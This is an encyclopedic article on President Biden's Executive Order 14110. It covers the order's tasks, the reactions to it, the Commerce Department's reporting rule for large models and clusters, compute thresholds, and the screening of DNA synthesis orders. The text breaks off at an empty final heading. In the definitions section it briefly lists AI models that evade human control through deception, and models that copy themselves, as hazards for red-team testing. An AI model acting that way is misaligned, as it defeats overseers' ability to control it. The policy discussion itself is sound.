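# Executive Order 14110: President Biden's 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI

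## What the order said in October 2023, and the first reactions

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his administration's main policy on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. He gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines, from writing safety guidelines to hiring engineers, and directed the Commerce Department to collect information from the companies that build the largest AI models and the owners of the largest computing clusters. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

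An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the rest of the executive branch. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the form. An order has the force of law only if the president already has the power it relies on, either under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress has delegated it. A president can therefore tell agencies how to use their existing authority, but cannot write a new statute. Courts can hear challenges to what officials do under an order, Congress can undo an order that rests on delegated power, and a later president can generally revoke an order.

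The Federal Register's official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shows those limits. Agencies had to carry out the order with money Congress had already given them, and under section 13 the order creates no new right that anyone could enforce in court against the government. Its definition of "agency" leaves out the independent regulators, which presidents by custom do not command. So the Secretary of Labor "shall" publish guidance, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) "is encouraged to consider" using powers it already has.

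Biden issued the order about a year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Klare (2023), in *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety*, described it as a response to growing public anxiety about such programs. The administration had first persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments, which it announced in July 2023. By October, 15 companies had joined, according to The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The commitments were not enforceable as regulations. Congress had passed no law regulating AI developers, although the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was working on legislation.

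### What the order contained

Section 2 lists eight principles, and each has its own later section of tasks. The table gives one task from each.

| Subject | Example of a task | Who had to do it | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Write guidelines for developing and testing AI systems | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 270 |
| Innovation and competition | Start a pilot program giving researchers computing power and data | National Science Foundation | 90 |
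| Workers | Publish principles for employers that use AI | Department of Labor | 180 |
| Civil rights | Report on AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons | Attorney General | 365 |
| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | Set up a program to track clinical errors that result from AI | Department of Health and Human Services | 365 |
| Privacy | Write guidelines for judging privacy-protecting statistical methods | NIST | 365 |
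| Government use of AI | Issue guidance to agencies, including a requirement to name chief AI officers | Office of Management and Budget | 150 |
| Foreign policy | Plan international work on AI standards | Department of Commerce | 270 |

The safety section has the widest range, covering power grids and other critical infrastructure, labels for AI-generated images, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. But much of the order promotes the technology. Biden told the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to speed up visas for AI specialists, and discouraged agencies from blanket bans on staff use of generative AI. The longest deadline counted from the day of signing was 540 days, for four new research institutes. It fell in April 2025, three months after Biden's term ended.

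The order placed one duty directly on AI developers. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training plans, security and red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find flaws or dangerous capabilities in an AI system. For this requirement Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for the national defense.

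### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The reporting duty applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." A model had to meet every part of the definition in section 3(k).

Some conditions concern how the developer made the model and how general it is. The training data must be broad, and the training generally uses self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, without human-written labels. The model must contain "at least tens of billions" of parameters, or adjustable numbers. That phrase sets no exact minimum, so lawyers could have argued over whether a model with 15 billion qualified. The model must also be applicable across a wide range of contexts, which excludes a program that only reads mammograms, however large.

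To meet the rest of the definition, a model must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A developer therefore could not exclude a model from the definition by showing that it performed poorly on a dangerous task if a little further training would improve its performance enough.

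The text gives three examples of such danger:

- The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The comparison is with what an amateur could do otherwise, so a model could qualify without teaching a specialist anything.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets.
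- It permits the evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation." Here the model's own behavior can be the hazard, with no criminal or foreign government in the picture.

The words "such as" come before the examples, so a model that posed a comparable risk in some other way would also count.

Under the final sentence of the definition, a model still qualifies if its developer supplies it with safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the unsafe capabilities. Without this rule, a developer might have argued that a chatbot was not dangerous because it had been trained to refuse requests for help with weapons, as companies commonly do. Section 4.6 contains a reason for the rule: once a developer has posted a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) on the internet, other people can remove the safeguards.

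The definition was hard to apply because companies had to report planned training as well as finished models, and nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Biden therefore based the reporting requirement on a computing threshold, 10^26 operations for most models, until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

### What the order left out

Developers did not need a license to train or release a model, though Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had supported licensing for advanced systems. Biden did not ban any category of high-risk use. Companies did not have to publish their training data or details of their models, since the reports went to the government. Biden asked only for a public consultation and a report with recommendations on models with freely available weights.

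Biden's account of the order was stronger than its text. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) said companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used." Section 4.2 required companies to report test results, but it set no standard the results had to meet and gave no official the power to block the release of a model that did badly. A company could in principle have reported alarming results and released the model the next day without breaching the reporting duty.

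### Reactions in autumn 2023

The day after the signing, The White House (2023) published a page of praise from members of Congress, companies, unions and advocacy groups. The AI Policy Institute reported that 69 percent of voters polled supported the order and 15 percent opposed it, with 64 percent support among Republicans. The institute advocates stricter AI regulation and chose the questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

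The harshest industry criticism came from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, NetChoice's general counsel, Carl Szabo, argued that existing regulations already govern AI and that new ones would keep new companies out of the market. He also warned that any investment in AI could now be "shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats," although the order contains no such power. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023) noted that Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed the order, so Szabo's statement doesn't reliably show what those companies thought.

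Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in facial recognition, responded to the "red tape" criticism in Marketplace's *Biden's executive order aims to limit the harms of AI* (2023). She said early car companies had not wanted seatbelts, licenses or traffic lights either, and that an industry can easily present accountability as hostility to innovation.

A more careful objection concerned what the order might lead to. Adam Thierer, an innovation policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote on social media that the administration seemed ready to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI," The Washington Times (2023) reported. Testimony from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise described the order's many tasks as groundwork for likely regulation. The order's text gives this objection some support.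 Section 4.3 directed the Department of Homeland Security to build NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk into its guidelines for critical infrastructure, and agencies then had to take steps toward making appropriate parts of those guidelines mandatory.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked a draft of the order as "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures." In *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement about AI regulation generally, Cruz said the most onerous proposals were licensing, a new agency to police computer code, and mandatory impact assessments before anyone may use an AI system. Biden's order included neither licensing nor such an agency, and its closest equivalent to the mandatory assessments applied to the government's own use of AI. Aaron Levie,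 the chief executive of the software company Box, described the order as "thoughtful but scoped oversight focused on practical risks," in a comment that the White House reprinted.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had a mixed reaction. The White House quoted Tom Quaadman, who ran the Chamber's technology center, praising the order's measures on skilled immigration, coordination within government, and faster work on standards. FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* also reported his concern that the short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time to hear from the people affected and would produce "ill-informed rulemaking." Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told FedScoop that trade groups' resistance was no surprise and that both parties saw a need for regulation, but he also expected agencies to miss deadlines. Alondra Nelson,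 a former head of the White House science office, agreed that carrying out the order would be hard, but she was encouraged by the new White House AI Council, a group of senior officials responsible for coordinating the agencies.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), whose members include Adobe, Apple and Google, gave the order "top-level support." Its head of public policy, Paul Lekas, welcomed the focus on high-risk uses in the review of foundation models, but he thought the demands on companies were "not well calibrated to those risks." He also feared that the FTC's attention to competition in AI would weaken American leadership. The order's second principle is based on the opposite view, that dominant firms can use their control of chips, computing power and data against smaller rivals, and that when the government prevents this, small developers drive innovation.

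By January 2024, opponents were focusing on the order's use of the Defense Production Act. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) described a campaign by the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against using emergency powers to extract information from companies. The administration answered that the threat AI posed to national security justified using the law.

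Civil rights groups mostly welcomed the order and asked for more. The American Civil Liberties Union had sent its requests to Vice President Kamala Harris in August, in *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023). When the order appeared, an ACLU representative praised its provisions against discrimination but voiced concern about those on law enforcement and national security. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also wanted more action on harmful police uses of AI. Seeley George (2023), of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, thought it unclear whether the order would make anyone safer. Access Now's *White House Executive Order on AI* called for bans on some biometric recognition.

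The order's text supports these worries. Section 7.2 directs agencies to prevent discrimination when they use AI in benefits programs, but exempts their civil and criminal enforcement powers. The order gave the Attorney General a year to write a report recommending best practices for policing. Its rules for government use of AI do not cover national security systems. The administration left those to the separate memorandum, due in draft within 270 days, which was to set risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety.

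Some conservatives also objected to the same provisions. Christopher Rufo of the Manhattan Institute, in a post that appears in the Washington Examiner's *What Biden’s artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity*, wrote that the order would force AI companies to address algorithmic discrimination and would embed critical race theory in AI. Section 7 assigns its tasks to agencies rather than companies, and much of it concerns enforcing existing civil rights laws.

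People who wanted binding limits on powerful AI thought the order was too weak. Scientific American's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* reported that experts thought it went beyond the voluntary agreements but not far enough. In *Biden’s New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI*, Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called it "only a first step." Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said it mirrored the framework for AI legislation he had written with Republican Josh Hawley. That framework included a licensing regime, which the order did not. Blumenthal added that Congress must put such standards into law.

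The order's supporters hardly disputed the point. Nelson defended the order by saying Biden had acted "within the full range" of the administration's authority. Navrina Singh, the founder of the AI governance company Credo AI, said the order was the right move for the moment because nobody could expect perfect policy while Congress was still discussing legislation. Biden himself said at the signing, "We need Congress to act."

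## Reporting on large AI models and computing clusters in 2024

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a dual-use foundation model. The department also had to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a set of machines networked fast enough to train one model together.

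### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Under the order's text in the Federal Register, a developer had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from physical and digital intrusion
- who owned and who held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the model's results in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives

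Biden left it to NIST to write guidance on red-team testing. Until that guidance came out, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to get or use, could find and exploit software flaws, could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself. The requirement covered only testing that a company "has conducted," so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report, and this section did not oblige it to run the test.

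Cluster owners had to report only that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had. The duty applied even to an owner who never trained a model, such as a cloud provider that rented its machines to others.

### The thresholds and their arithmetic

The interim threshold for models was more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single datacenter, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

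A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second performs 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the maximum, the same training takes about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered owners who could train a reportable model in roughly a month. The owner of a cluster one-tenth as fast did not have to report the cluster, but could still pass the model threshold after about 290 days at 40 percent of its maximum speed.

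A reportable cluster needed about 100,000 chips if each performed roughly 10^15 operations per second. *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a higher speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. At that speed, about 50,000 chips would be enough. The higher number assumes "sparsity," a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Biden's order did not specify which speed to use, so the owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued that the cluster fell below the threshold.

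The model threshold was high for its time. Morrison Foerster calculated that it was about 318 times the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. The firm also cites a report in *Time* that a Biden official said the aim was to exclude existing models but cover the next generation.

### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. BIS later explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the survey went to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public." But Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under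 Defense Production Act* that companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard. Two companies could therefore have reported good results from tests of very different difficulty.

Commerce gave the public little information about the survey. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from July 2024, found no published details beyond the department's social media statements that reporting had begun. Some of the questions can be guessed from a later comment by SIIA (2024), the software trade association, which broadly supported the order. SIIA asked BIS to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and to recognize that outside evaluators can rarely decide whether a model is fit for release. It also discussed the survey's collection of benchmark scores and its questions about tests for dangerous capabilities. The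 survey therefore seems to have covered how companies made decisions about risk as well as what their models could do.

In late October 2024, the Commerce Department announced in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that companies had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. The department named no companies and described no results. The announcement is a little puzzling because BIS had written the month before that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use." Companies may have reported tests of smaller models, or of models they had not yet released.

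### The rule that BIS proposed in September 2024

On 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule that would have turned the survey into regular reporting. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the January survey as a pilot for the rule. BIS gave the public until 11 October to comment, and the rule would not be binding until BIS issued a final version.

A company would have had to email BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Notices would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to respond to a request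 for clarification. After its activity stopped, the company would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies," and that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

The draft also changed the technical tests:

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
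|---|---|---|
| Model | Training took more than 10^26 operations | A training run uses more than 10^26 operations |
| Cluster's network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster's location | All machines in a single datacenter | No such condition |
| Cluster's theoretical speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |

Requiring a faster network would have excluded some clusters. Dropping the single-datacenter condition would have added others, since an owner could no longer avoid the test by splitting machines between two neighboring buildings joined by a fast link.

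BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Without that rule, one company could have reported half as much computing as another for identical training. BIS defined the new term "training run" as "any process" by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, but did not make clear whether the operations in separate stages should be added together. For example, if a company trained a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it with 5 × 10^25 more, the total would exceed the threshold, though neither stage would on its own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) complained that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report.

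The duty to notify BIS depended only on the amount of computing used in training. The draft repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, including its conditions about dangerous capability, but required a company to send a notice for "any AI model training run" above the threshold. The developer of a weather model above the threshold would have had to notify BIS, and could then have explained that the model posed no serious risk. A worse problem for the government was that the developer of a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have had no duty to send a notice.

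### Comments from industry and safety groups

Trade associations objected mainly to how often companies would have to report. SIIA and CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and CCIA asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports only. All three divided the estimated 5,000 hours by 15 companies, got 333 hours each, and considered that too low. The Chamber explained that a single report would need contributions from the people who run the computers, test the models, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. But it was wrong to describe 333 hours as the maximum per company, because the same total would come to 1,000 hours each if only five companies had to report.

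Even several thousand hours of compliance work a year would be a small expense for a company with 100,000 AI chips. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) likewise called compliance costs minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running clusters. The center, which advocates stricter AI regulation, supported quarterly reports. SIIA's worry about emerging start-ups looks weak because few start-ups could afford to cross either threshold.

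The trade groups had a better case when they asked for clarity on repeated reports. The Chamber asked whether an owner who had already reported a cluster must report it again every quarter, and CCIA proposed that such owners just confirm that it was still running. In its introduction to the draft, BIS had promised that a company with no changes could send "a simple notification to that effect," but the regulation itself provided a short form only for companies with no reportable activity.

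SIIA and CCIA also thought email was not secure enough for such sensitive information, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. BIS required email only for the quarterly notices and left the method for submitting detailed answers to later instructions. But even a notice could reveal that a company planned a very large training run within six months, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. All three trade groups asked for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which people can request government records. BIS had already promised confidential treatment under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm the national defense.

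Supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download, said ownership would be hard to report. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, pointed out that many open-source projects have no specific owner and have contributors around the world. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* that volunteers would struggle to report who "owns" or "possesses" a model and might stop contributing. The draft rule partly addressed this problem because only those who conducted the training run or acquired the cluster had to notify BIS, not someone who downloaded a finished model and made small changes. But a company that trained a huge model and then published the weights would still have had trouble saying who possessed them, since thousands of strangers might have copies. Mozilla also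 asked BIS to explain when a project counts as "planned," an important term because the rule looked six months ahead.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, thought quarterly reports were too slow for emergencies. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) proposed on its behalf that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovery. Under the quarterly schedule, if a company found such a capability on 16 April, its next notice would not be due until 15 July, and it would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions.

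Chaudhry also wanted raw red-team data, including odd results that testers might discard, and anonymous profiles of the testers showing their expertise and any conflicts of interest. An average can hide the one answer in a thousand that would help someone make a weapon. But raw data would increase the damage from a leak, and SIIA had already warned that BIS might receive more information than it could use. Another proposal was a confidential channel for employees to contact BIS directly, which would have given the agency some check on the companies' reports about themselves. Chaudhry also called for a national registry of large collections of AI chips, with chipmakers reporting big sales.

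The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but doubted that reporting would be enough. It argued that companies under commercial pressure could still release models without sufficient testing unless the law required safety measures or made clear who was liable for harm.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Both the survey and the proposed rule relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. That section lets the president obtain information and require reports as "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries.

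BIS argued that AI safety matters to defense. Makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive, so the government must know who is building them. It needs test results because a model that behaves unpredictably could cause a fatal accident in a weapon, and security information because an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model. Adversaries might also use dual-use foundation models to develop their own weapons, and the government has to prepare for that.

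Critics thought this stretched the law. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, told a House hearing in March 2024 that the president lacked the authority to impose such duties on private companies, The Washington Times (2024) reported. He said the order would let the government monitor a whole industry for risks unrelated to production. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, called the use of the act unprecedented and sued for government records about the order.

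Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, published by the free-market Mercatus Center, set out the legal argument in the most detail. Mehra argued that section 705 covers only information that helps to administer the DPA, and that presidents have used the act mainly to secure supplies of physical goods, while AI is not in short supply. Mehra added that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read unclear statutes as granting powers of great economic or political significance.

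Mehra's argument relies partly on presenting discrimination, fraud and the labeling of AI content as purposes of the reporting requirement, but those phrases come from the order's general statements of policy. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defense and to protecting critical infrastructure, which Congress has included in the DPA's definition of national defense. Mehra also thought courts would probably defer to President Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a defense against foreign adversaries. If so, the dispute is much more about the justification a president gives than about whether the government may demand information from AI developers.

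LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, considered the public objections weak, including the claims that the DPA concerns production rather than restriction and that AI is not a national emergency. It was more troubled that the reporting was to be "ongoing." Earlier surveys had each covered an industry at a single point in time, and BIS had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. His remark has no legal force, but it shows how unusual a permanent reporting system would have been.

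BIS probably had the better argument for its January survey based on the wording of the statute, but the standing quarterly reports were easier to challenge. LawAI knew of no lawsuit against the requirement by July 2024, and Trump revoked the order six months later. Republicans had called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act overreach, but Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Biden had used only the act's power to gather information, which is far milder than its power to make companies accept government contracts.

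### The argument over computing thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can also check it. Heim and Koessler recommended using training compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and warned against using it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs. BIS's plan for a short notice followed by detailed questions roughly fits that advice.

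Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods can make a smaller model outperform a larger one. Omaar cited the paper and proposed thresholds based on performance, in line with draft guidelines from Commerce's own AI Safety Institute. Such thresholds would measure danger more directly, but they would not work for planned models, and advance notice was one of BIS's main aims.

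Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models and clusters just below the reporting limits, as Nvidia had once designed chips to fall just under export control limits. SIIA and CCIA both asked for a consistent way to count operations and recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

People who accepted a threshold disagreed about whether to raise or lower it. BIS expected updates to limit the number of additional companies that had to report, which implies raising the threshold as large training runs became common. Mozilla wanted a review at least every six months, partly to keep the focus on the most advanced models. But Chaudhry observed that developers were learning to get the same abilities from less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities. BIS cited an April 2024 survey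 by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing developers use, to support its claim that virtually no model in use exceeded 10^26 operations. Later laws adopted the 10^26 figure.

### What happened to the proposed rule

BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. There seems to be no public record that BIS has since finalized the rule or formally withdrawn it. A summary of Commerce's 2025 regulatory agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists two withdrawn proposals, neither of which is the AI rule. This is weak evidence that the rule was not withdrawn, because the summary covers only regulations that affect international trade. The draft cited Biden's order as part of its legal authority, alongside the DPA and a 2012 order that delegates powers under the act. After the revocation, BIS would have had to rely on the other two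 to finish the rule.

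## Biological risk and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, 2023 to 2026

Biden's order gave more attention to biological weapons than to any other weapons that AI might help someone build. It set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences and started federal work on synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA or RNA to order check each customer's order and identity.

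### Why the order focused on DNA purchases

Biologists routinely buy DNA online. A customer sends the supplier a sequence written in four letters, one for each of DNA's chemical units (nucleotides), and the supplier makes and ships the molecule. Laboratories can now assemble such pieces into genes and even whole genomes of bacteria and viruses, as Wang (2026) explained in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on site.

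An AI model can supply a design or advice, but someone must still make the physical material, and will often need to buy DNA to do it. A supplier can refuse a dangerous order no matter which model the customer used, even one whose weights anyone can download. Screening therefore still works if an AI company's safeguards fail.

A supplier that screens orders first compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the material. Many customers do. Vaccine researchers, for example, need pieces of dangerous viruses. The supplier reports suspicious orders to the authorities and keeps records in case investigators need them.

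The idea of screening DNA orders is much older than the executive order. In 2006, journalists from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a home address, according to the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, and the next year a federal advisory board recommended building a screening system. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the government's first guidance to 2010. Both this guidance and its 2023 revision were voluntary.

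### The tasks in section 4.4

Section 4.4 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) began by ordering two studies. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had to consult AI companies and outside testers, tell the president which types of model posed such risks, and recommend ways to regulate or oversee their training, release and use. The Defense Department had 120 days to hire the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study AI and biosecurity. The study also had to cover the government's pathogen data, which developers might use to train models, and the ways AI could reduce biological risk.

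The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a screening framework covering how officials would identify dangerous sequences, how suppliers should check orders and customers, and how suppliers should report concerns. By the same date, NIST had to start working with industry on technical specifications, ways to manage databases of dangerous sequences, and ways to verify that a supplier's screening worked. Biden wanted the framework to guide NIST's work, so the detailed standards would therefore come after the framework, even though the framework depended on them.

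Biden told OSTP to "encourage" DNA makers to screen orders, and used research grants as an incentive. Within 180 days of the framework's release, agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require recipients, as a condition of funding, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. A university with a federal grant would have had to change suppliers if its usual one did not screen. That supplier would have lost those customers but broken no rule, and a privately funded company could have continued to buy from it.

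Homeland Security also had to develop stress tests of the screening systems and report the results each year to senior White House officials. The order did not require it to publish the results.

### The lower threshold for biological models

Biden set the interim reporting threshold for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" at 10^23 operations, 1,000 times lower than for other models. These models learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and can then predict what a protein does or propose a new one.

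The order gives no reason for the lower threshold. The most likely reason is that biological models are much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have covered none of them. A specialized model might also become dangerous with far less training than a general one, because it doesn't have to learn unrelated subjects.

About 100 chips could reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in a month, so a start-up or a well-equipped university could cross it. Reaching the general threshold in the same time would take 100,000 chips.

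A few models exceeded the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of data processed. By that estimate, the Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM, with 100 billion parameters and a trillion pieces of data, took about 6 × 10^23 operations. ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, took about 2 × 10^24, but it came out in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

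The wording left some doubt about who had to report. A protein model might be too specialized and too small to count as a dual-use foundation model. But the interim rule covered "any model" above the threshold, so the developer of a protein model that large could not safely have ignored the rule.

In its September 2024 draft rule in the Federal Register, BIS wrote that biological models above 10^23 operations would "be addressed in a separate survey." The text of the proposed regulation included only the general threshold. BIS doesn't appear to have announced the survey before the order was revoked.

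In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended that the Commerce Department's AI testing center evaluate the capabilities of biological design tools, including non-commercial ones.

### What the two studies found

Homeland Security finished its report in April 2024 and published it that June. The department concluded that AI could make it easier for people at every level of skill to plan and carry out chemical or biological attacks. It also warned that American rules on biological and chemical security had gaps, and that wider use of AI could make those gaps more dangerous. It favored cooperation between government, AI developers and scientists over a licensing system for models. This cooperation would include shared guidelines and voluntary testing before release.

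*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published by the National Academies in March 2025, found that AI tools could already design fairly simple things such as toxins and help modify existing pathogens, but that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch. It described a shortage of suitable data as the main obstacle and recommended that the government watch for new datasets that might remove it. It also stressed that making a pathogen in the laboratory remained a serious bottleneck, which supports the order's focus on physical material.

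The finding about viruses was soon out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. They had based the designs on a well-known virus that is harmless to people, so the result was still far from a new human pathogen.

### The framework of April 2024

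OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024. Suppliers that followed it had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order for "sequences of concern." These were at first defined as sequences that best matched organisms and toxins on existing federal control lists. From 13 October 2026, suppliers would have to check every stretch of 50 nucleotides, and the definition would also cover other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Suppliers could choose their own screening software and were to apply NIST's standards "where available," according to *Providers* (2025), a guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

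The framework required both companies that sold DNA and makers of benchtop synthesizers to attest publicly that they complied. Twist Bioscience (2024), a large California DNA maker, did so on 16 October 2024, stating that it screened orders and customers, reported suspicious requests, kept records and protected its computer systems.

In September 2024 OSTP revised the framework. An authorized representative of the supplier now had to sign the attestation and renew it by 1 January each year, and the supplier had to promise to tell customers if it stopped complying. Suppliers had to check every customer's identity, even for harmless orders, but could skip checking a customer's purpose if a sequence of concern posed no known risk. The revision clarified who was responsible for an attestation but did not require anyone outside the supplier to test whether its screening worked.

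OSTP's revision also gave researchers more time by moving the start of the funding condition from October 2024 to 26 April 2025. From that date, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024), funders including the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy were to require researchers to buy from suppliers that had attested. Buyers could meet the requirement by checking a supplier's website for the attestation.

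### The replacement of the framework, 2025 to 2026

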